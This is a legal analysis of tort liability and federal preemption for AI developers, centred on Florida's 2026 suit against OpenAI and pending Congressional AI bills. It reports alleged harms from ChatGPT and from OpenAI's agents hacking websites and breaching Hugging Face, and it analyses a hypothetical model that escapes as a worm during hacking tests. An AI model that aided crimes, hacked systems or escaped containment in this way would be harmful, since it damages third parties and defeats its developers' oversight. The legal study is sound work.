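The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court in Highlands County on June 1, 2026. In its *Complaint* (2026), Florida alleges that ChatGPT has addicted minors, aided mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, and that OpenAI advertised it as safe. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance.

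The nuisance count rests on the conduct alleged in the other nine counts. Florida defines a public nuisance as anything that annoys the community or harms public health, which is broader than the usual definition of interference with a public right. The remedies it seeks include abatement, permanent injunctions, damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

Florida's case is less speculative than Hunt's because it relies mainly on harms that the state says have already happened. Catastrophic risk comes up in the design-defect claim, which depends partly on whether ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits. Florida counts human extinction among those dangers and points out that the defendants themselves have warned of it.

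OpenAI moved the case to federal court. It argued that the suit raised federal questions because Florida had cited the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which restricts the collection of data from children under 13. Florida replied that it cited COPPA violations only as one way to prove a breach of the state's consumer protection law and had expressly disclaimed any federal claim, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026).

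The federal court returned Florida's suit against OpenAI to state court in September 2026. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported that the judge found no jurisdiction and no "complete preemption". Under that rare doctrine, a federal statute replaces state law so thoroughly that courts treat a state claim as a federal one, and the defendant can move the case to federal court. State courts can hear ordinary preemption as a defence, so OpenAI may still argue that federal law overrides some of Florida's claims.

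In the latest reported step in the case, Florida asked the state court on September 28 for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. Florida also objects to the chatbot using first-person language and prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. Its evidence includes a breach of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and attempted hacks of US government websites, all involving OpenAI's agents. Florida argues that the defendants have publicly endorsed such restrictions: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

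OpenAI has raised other defences in private suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which also features in the state's complaint. It asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A victim's widow is also contesting a First Amendment defence, as Law360 reported in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. That defence is federal but does not involve displacement.

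### Could developers use the two-step argument?

*AEP* does not directly bar Hunt's suit or Florida's, because neither plaintiff brought a federal common-law claim that a statute could displace.

New York City's climate suit failed even though the city pleaded state law, because the Second Circuit decided that only federal law could govern the dispute. An AI developer could make the same argument about a model that people use in every state. AI liability scholars have paid little attention to *AEP*, so predictions about how the argument would fare rest on the climate cases.

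This argument would be strongest against Florida's attempt to restrict the development of new models. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and if it can't build a model, nobody in any state can use that model. A Florida judge would in effect be setting safety requirements for the whole country, and a judge elsewhere might set different ones. Keeping minors in Florida off ChatGPT would not have that effect, nor would Hunt's proposed injunction, which applied only in Hawaii. Damages are harder to classify. Under the Second Circuit's reasoning, a large enough award could make a company change its conduct everywhere, especially if maintaining a separate model for one state would be expensive.

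State law usually still applies to a widely distributed product, as Boulder pointed out about defective cars. Carbon dioxide harms people who may never have dealt with the company that emitted it, whereas OpenAI offers ChatGPT directly to people in Florida. Florida alleges that OpenAI has millions of users in the state and earns millions of dollars a year from them. Those contacts would probably satisfy even the direct-effects test that the federal government proposed in *Suncor*.

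The analogy with pollution is closer when an AI system harms people who never used it. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine a company that tests its model by having it write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm escapes and damages millions of machines worldwide. The owners of those machines would have as little connection with the developer as the Vermont landowners in *Ouellette* had with the paper mill across the lake.

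Under *Ouellette*, the victims could sue only under the law of the state where the worm escaped. But the Supreme Court derived that rule from the Clean Water Act, which gives the state where the pollution originates a special role in issuing permits. Without a similar statute for AI, courts would normally use their own rules for choosing between state laws, which often favour the place of injury.

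A developer would also need to identify a federal statute that had displaced the federal common law. COPPA governs children's data, so it does not directly address shootings or computer worms. If no statute had displaced the federal common law, a developer that persuaded a court to apply it might face a federal nuisance claim instead, as Milwaukee did in 1972.

To avoid this, the developer could cite the Second Circuit's refusal to create a federal claim over foreign emissions, which the Clean Air Act did not cover. But the court refused because of the risk to foreign policy, which matters little when a California company harms someone in Florida. Developers would gain more from a ruling in *Suncor* that the Constitution itself bars state claims over interstate harm.

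### How AI harms compare with emissions

An injury from AI can be much easier to trace to one defendant than an injury from climate change. Greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere, so a court can estimate a company's share of emissions but can't link a particular flood to that company's gas. If a man plans a crime with a chatbot, the record of the conversation may show which model he used and how it replied. A jury would still have to decide whether the replies contributed to the crime, and the criminal's own choice gives the developer another defence.

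Other AI harms leave no such record. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which system. The developer, a company that adapted the model and the person who used it may also share responsibility.

The harms that Hunt feared, such as job losses, most resemble climate change because many systems from many companies could contribute to them. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that tort law can deal well with harms such as election interference, which do not translate easily into physical injury or property damage. A disaster that started with one model would be closer to the fumes in *Tennessee Copper*, because it could spread across many states and still have an identifiable source.

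AI also has fewer major contributors than climate change. The five power companies in *AEP* produced only a small share of the world's emissions. A handful of companies dominate the most advanced AI development, and Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A judgment against one of them could affect a large share of that development. *Hunt* shows that this may not be enough for an injunction, because even a few competitors can keep supplying similar systems.

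A plaintiff with a past injury can avoid the problem Hunt faced by seeking damages, which compensate a victim whatever the defendant's competitors do. Seeking damages does not avoid displacement, as Kivalina showed, but it gives the court a more manageable task, because a jury in a negligence case decides whether a company took reasonable care on a particular occasion.

Florida's proposed injunction would require a judge to decide what guardrails are adequate for models that do not yet exist, and who is independent enough to supply them. That is similar to setting emissions caps for power plants, which Justice Ginsburg thought an expert agency could do better than a judge. Even without such an agency for AI, a judge has a practical reason to hesitate because the task is difficult, whichever law applies.

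### Tort law alongside regulation

Damages are a poor remedy for a catastrophe because they come after the event and may far exceed what the developer can pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore treat tort law as a supplement to regulation, and would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. But they think the threat of liability can give developers a reason to be careful until the United States has adequate rules for advanced AI.

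They argue that a developer may be liable under existing law if it negligently causes physical injury or property damage. Courts could also impose strict liability, which requires payment even from a company that took every reasonable precaution. Courts do this for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, but they rarely add to the list. Courts in different states may rule differently, as they have in suits against gun makers over mass shootings. A 2024 primer that Ramakrishnan co-wrote for RAND, a research organisation, likewise describes substantial liability under existing tort law and uncertainty about how courts will apply it.

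Van der Merwe and colleagues would keep tort law even after strong regulation arrives, because regulators may fall behind a fast-changing technology. A court can examine what happened in a particular case. They also suggest that companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one central agency. Ginsburg, by contrast, saw the number of judges involved as a weakness. Both points seem right. Many courts are less consistent than one agency, which matters more for injunctions than for damages because a company can pay different awards but may be unable to obey conflicting orders.

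The three authors accept that a legislature may protect developers that comply with safety regulations from tort claims, but urge caution. Courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, so tort law can encourage companies to do more than the rules require. This bears on preemption, although a compliance defence is narrower, because a broad preemption clause can also bar claims against a developer that broke the rules.

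In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027, law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability, and for punitive damages (damages beyond compensation) when a smaller accident could have been a catastrophe. A company that would be bankrupt after a catastrophe has too little financial reason to prevent one, so Weil wants courts to make it pay for that risk after a smaller accident, while it still has the money.

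If an accident caused $10 million of damage but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion, the expected cost of the larger disaster would be $1 billion, a hundred times the actual damage. Ordinary compensation would not cover that risk. Punitive damages could make the company pay for it, but a court would need a credible estimate of the probability, and experts disagree widely about catastrophic risks from AI. Awards on this scale would also face a constitutional challenge, because the Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would seldom satisfy due process.

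Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, under which a developer is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. He argues it suits general-purpose models because it is flexible and takes more account of the benefits they bring to people other than the developer. He would extend it in two ways. First, developers would owe a duty to prevent some economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. Second, if a model did something closely analogous to a crime, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, the plaintiff could reach a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

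He also warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own systems. Florida's complaint, for example, uses warnings from OpenAI's own scientists as evidence that the company knew of the danger and released its product anyway. Strict liability would make such evidence less important, because the plaintiff would not have to prove carelessness. But Weil's punitive damages could give a developer a new reason not to find out how close an accident came to catastrophe. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts must have the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce these risks.

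## How federal AI laws would affect tort claims

Congress could pass a statute ending state tort suits against AI developers, but it had not done so by early December 2026. The president has tried to curb state AI laws without waiting for Congress, but his power over tort law is much weaker than Congress's.

President Trump's December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force in the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court. The order's suggested grounds include that such laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt them. The order also made some federal broadband money depend on a state's AI laws and asked two federal agencies to consider whether their powers could override some of those laws.

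An executive order can direct federal officials, but it cannot preempt state law by itself. An agency can preempt state law only if Congress has given it the power, as the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). An agency's opinion that federal law bars tort suits carries less weight than a regulation. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Food and Drug Administration had declared that its approval of drug labels preempted state claims. The Court gave that declaration no weight and upheld a $6.7 million award to Diana Levine, who lost her forearm after a drug injection.

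The task force can ask a judge to strike down a statute such as SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, but it can't withdraw an injured person's negligence claim. At most, government lawyers can argue in that person's case that existing federal law bars the claim, as they did for the oil companies in *Suncor*. The argument that a state law interferes with interstate commerce has also been harder to win since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In that case, the Court held that effects on farms in other states were not enough by themselves to strike down a California law on pork sales.

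By October 2026 the administration was promoting lawsuits as a way to enforce AI safety (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported that the White House wanted lawsuits instead of new rules, though experts doubted that US law covered AI agents that act on their own. This policy fits poorly with the government's position in *Suncor*, because a Supreme Court ruling that state tort law cannot reach harms that spread across the country could weaken the lawsuits on which the White House is relying.

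### Bills that would create a regulator

Three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls a remarkable political shift. Any of the three would probably displace a federal common-law suit to restrict a dangerous model, because *AEP* requires only that Congress has given an agency the decision. The effect on state claims depends on the wording, and a few words can matter a lot, as in the FRONTIER Act.

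That bill grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden many state AI laws for three years. The draft preserved common-law remedies, including product liability claims, according to a summary by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but thought its preemption so broad that it would do more harm than good.

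The *FRONTIER Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would preempt state law more narrowly but does not mention tort claims. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of information about catastrophic risks, outside audits, or safety incident reporting. It would preserve "generally applicable" laws that do not target AI developers and laws that protect minors.

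A developer could argue that "requirement" includes duties under tort law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court interpreted the word that way in a statute on medical devices and, with only Justice Ginsburg dissenting, dismissed claims by a patient whose catheter had burst during surgery. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the justices unanimously held that the phrase "a law or regulation" in a boat-safety statute did not cover common-law claims. Under the July bill, a claim that a developer should have warned the public about a model's dangers would be the most vulnerable to the developer's argument, because it concerns disclosure. The plaintiff could answer that negligence law is old and applies to everyone. The plaintiff's reading seems better, but the sentence in the earlier draft would have avoided the dispute.

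The July bill also makes its emergency procedure the only means by which federal departments, agencies, officers and employees may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause therefore does not stop a state judge from issuing an injunction. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the July version as referred to committee. Trahan's later revision would set no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three bills.

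Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If an approved model then hurt someone, the developer would probably argue that a jury could not find fault with a model the regulator had approved. A catheter maker won with that argument in *Riegel*, where the statute had an express preemption clause, but a drug maker lost with it in *Wyeth*, where the statute had no such clause for prescription drugs. If the MONITOR Act leaves stronger state laws in force and has no clause like the one in *Riegel*, approval alone should not end most tort claims. A court order withdrawing an approved model would conflict with the federal approval more directly than an award of damages would.

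The third bill, the SAFE AI Act, was still a discussion draft in December 2026. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet federal safety standards, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A floor usually lets states impose stricter duties, although a developer could still dispute whether a jury's verdict counts as a stricter duty. Most of the measures would take 18 months to begin.

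### Bills that would create new claims

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would rely on courts rather than a new regulator. It would let people harmed by an AI system sue its developer under a federal product liability law, for example over a defective design or a missing warning. It would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could protect their residents further. A federal claim has an advantage that a savings clause cannot give, because neither preemption nor the two-step argument can defeat a claim that Congress created.

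Another bill, introduced by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their AI agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley's support for new AI regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call (*Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Trahan has also drafted a CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

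States could change their own tort law too. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, would define frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Courts would consider a developer's testing and safety protocols when deciding whether a model was defective. Such a law would remove one of OpenAI's defences in the Florida shooting cases, that ChatGPT is not a product. The July version of the FRONTIER Act protects generally applicable laws, such as long-standing negligence rules, but that protection would not cover a law based on the model bill because it would target AI developers specifically.

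### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson said the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation (New Vision, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026). Under the bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department.

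The draft would override state laws on frontier AI but leave child-safety laws in place. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the draft is also written to prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. This restriction would threaten Florida's request for an injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails. It would matter much less for an order keeping minors off ChatGPT, because that order would rest on different harms.

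A ban on suspending models does not by itself prevent a court from awarding damages. But damages come after the harm, and Anthropic's bill concerns disasters in which 50 people die or losses reach $1 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*). A state that feared such a disaster would have to rely on the Commerce Department to go to court. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, later said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

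### The nuclear bargain

Congress has limited some tort liability before. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a nuclear power plant must carry private insurance, now $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, though Congress has promised to consider further compensation. In return for the cap, they give up many of their usual legal defences after a serious accident, so victims need not prove carelessness. Claims go to federal court, but the judge mostly applies the tort law of the state where the accident happened.

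Supporters can point to Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. Insurers began paying evacuated families within days, and eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs. The shared fund also gives every operator a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the cap, partly because it considered a guaranteed fund a fair substitute for suing a company that might go bankrupt.

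The main objection is that the cap shifts the cost of the worst accidents from operators to victims or taxpayers. The Japanese government's cost estimates for the 2011 Fukushima disaster are several times the entire American fund. The US has never had an accident on that scale, so the law's handling of modest claims after Three Mile Island, though good, is weak evidence of how it would handle a catastrophe.

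An AI version of the Price-Anderson Act, which caps liability for nuclear accidents, would have far fewer companies to share the cost. The United States has more than 90 reactors but only a handful of leading AI developers. Five developers would each have to promise more than $3 billion to provide $16 billion. Insurers also have decades of data on reactors, while nobody can price the risk of a model escaping with similar confidence. Federal inspectors supervise reactors closely, which gives the public some protection when liability stops at the cap. A cap for AI developers would be hard to defend without similar supervision.

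### Ball's proposal for private oversight

Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the White House in 2025, proposed a different exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government body would license private organisations to write safety standards and audit developers against them. Joining would be voluntary. If a developer passed its audit, courts could not hold it liable when somebody else misused its model to cause harm, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The government could revoke the licence of an organisation that ignored violations.

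Ball argues that specialised private bodies can update their standards faster than a legislature or agency, and that developers gain some certainty about their liability for other people's crimes. The scheme is voluntary, so a company that dislikes the standards can stay out and face ordinary tort law.

But private regulators would need developers as customers, and a lenient regulator might attract more of them. Bullock argued that the evaluators in Anthropic's draft, who would need no licence, would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Ball's licensing system reduces that danger if the government notices lax audits before an accident. His plan also has no compensation fund, so someone injured by a criminal's misuse of AI would have to sue the criminal, who may have no money. Reviewing a different plan for frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026)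 argued that liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, would give the other obligations consequences.

A state that adopted Ball's plan could change only its own tort law, so a developer might still face claims under the law of another state where people were hurt. Congress could protect the developer nationwide. It could also limit state regulation without limiting tort suits, if it said so clearly. Ball's separate draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, proposed a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of state rules, while reinforcing the common law as a way to hold AI developers accountable.

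### An escaped worm under four legal settings

Suppose a developer in California is testing a model's hacking abilities when the model escapes as a computer worm. It spreads worldwide and damages computers owned by the state of Minnesota, which estimates its losses at $200 million. Minnesota sues for damages in its own courts under state negligence and nuisance law.

Without a federal AI statute, nothing in federal law plainly preempts Minnesota's claim. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims of hacking sue, but most of its provisions require intent, and it excludes claims over negligently designed software. The developer can't use diversity jurisdiction to move the suit to federal court, because a state is not a "citizen" under that rule.

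Minnesota still has to show that careless testing caused the damage, and no one can predict the verdict without knowing the facts of the test. The state might also have to sue in California if Minnesota's courts lack jurisdiction over a company that never directed the worm at Minnesota. Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, so Minnesota would have a stronger claim for ruined machines than for the cost of suspended services. It could plausibly win much less than $200 million even if federal law didn't stand in the way.

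Congress could authorise the Commerce Department to regulate the testing of dangerous models while preserving state tort claims. Even if the department had not acted, *AEP* would displace any federal nuisance claim seeking stricter containment, provided Congress had delegated the decision about how developers must contain their models. *Kivalina* indicates that a federal nuisance claim for damages would be displaced too.

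The state claim should survive. In *Sprietsma*, the Coast Guard had studied propeller guards for boats and decided not to require them. The Court still let a man sue the maker of an engine whose propeller had killed his wife. State tort claims can therefore survive when an agency has not acted, even though federal common law can be displaced in the same circumstances. That distinction is settled, but how it would apply to the worm is less certain, because a savings clause does not rule out every conflict. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints, and the Court barred a suit that would have required airbags. If the Commerce Department deliberately let developers choose among containment methods, a verdict requiring one method might fail for the same reason.

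**Express preemption.** Under settled law, Congress can bar state-law claims over AI, within its constitutional powers, and courts start with the statute's text. A clause barring all damages claims arising from the development of frontier models would end Minnesota's suit. In *Duke Power*, the Supreme Court left open whether Congress must give victims something in return when it removes a common-law remedy.

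The July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably leave most of the claim intact. Minnesota claims that the developer failed to contain the model, and containment is not one of the three preempted subjects. An added claim that the company should have reported the escape sooner would be more likely to be preempted, because incident reporting is one of those subjects. Minnesota's loss is below the bill's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage, but the threshold might still be met, because it concerns the risk from a single incident and the same worm may have caused far more damage elsewhere.

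If the Supreme Court has accepted the two-step argument, the outcome would depend on how broadly it ruled. The developer would argue that a worm, like carbon dioxide, crosses every border, and that fifty states cannot each decide how a laboratory in California should run its tests. Minnesota would answer that, unlike a climate plaintiff, it can trace its losses to one accident at one company. Minnesota has the better argument, but a ruling based on the equal sovereignty of the states could be broad enough to cover its case as well as climate cases.

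If federal common law governed the worm, the court would then have to decide whether Congress had displaced it. With no AI statute, the developer might argue that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act did so, pointing to the Act's exclusion of claims for negligent software design. If that argument failed, Minnesota could try to bring a federal nuisance claim. No court has decided how either argument would apply to an AI system.

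If Congress had created a regulator with authority over containment, *AEP* would probably bar the federal claim, and Minnesota might recover nothing. A savings clause might not preserve the state claim, because many such clauses provide only that the new statute does not preempt state law, and on the Second Circuit's reasoning a state needs the statute's permission to sue. Congress could guard against this by expressly authorising state tort claims for AI harms. Even the oil companies in *Suncor* accept that it can do so if it is clear enough. It could also create a federal claim, as the SAFE AI Act draft would. Without one of these provisions, an AI safety law could leave Minnesota with a weaker case than if Congress had done nothing.
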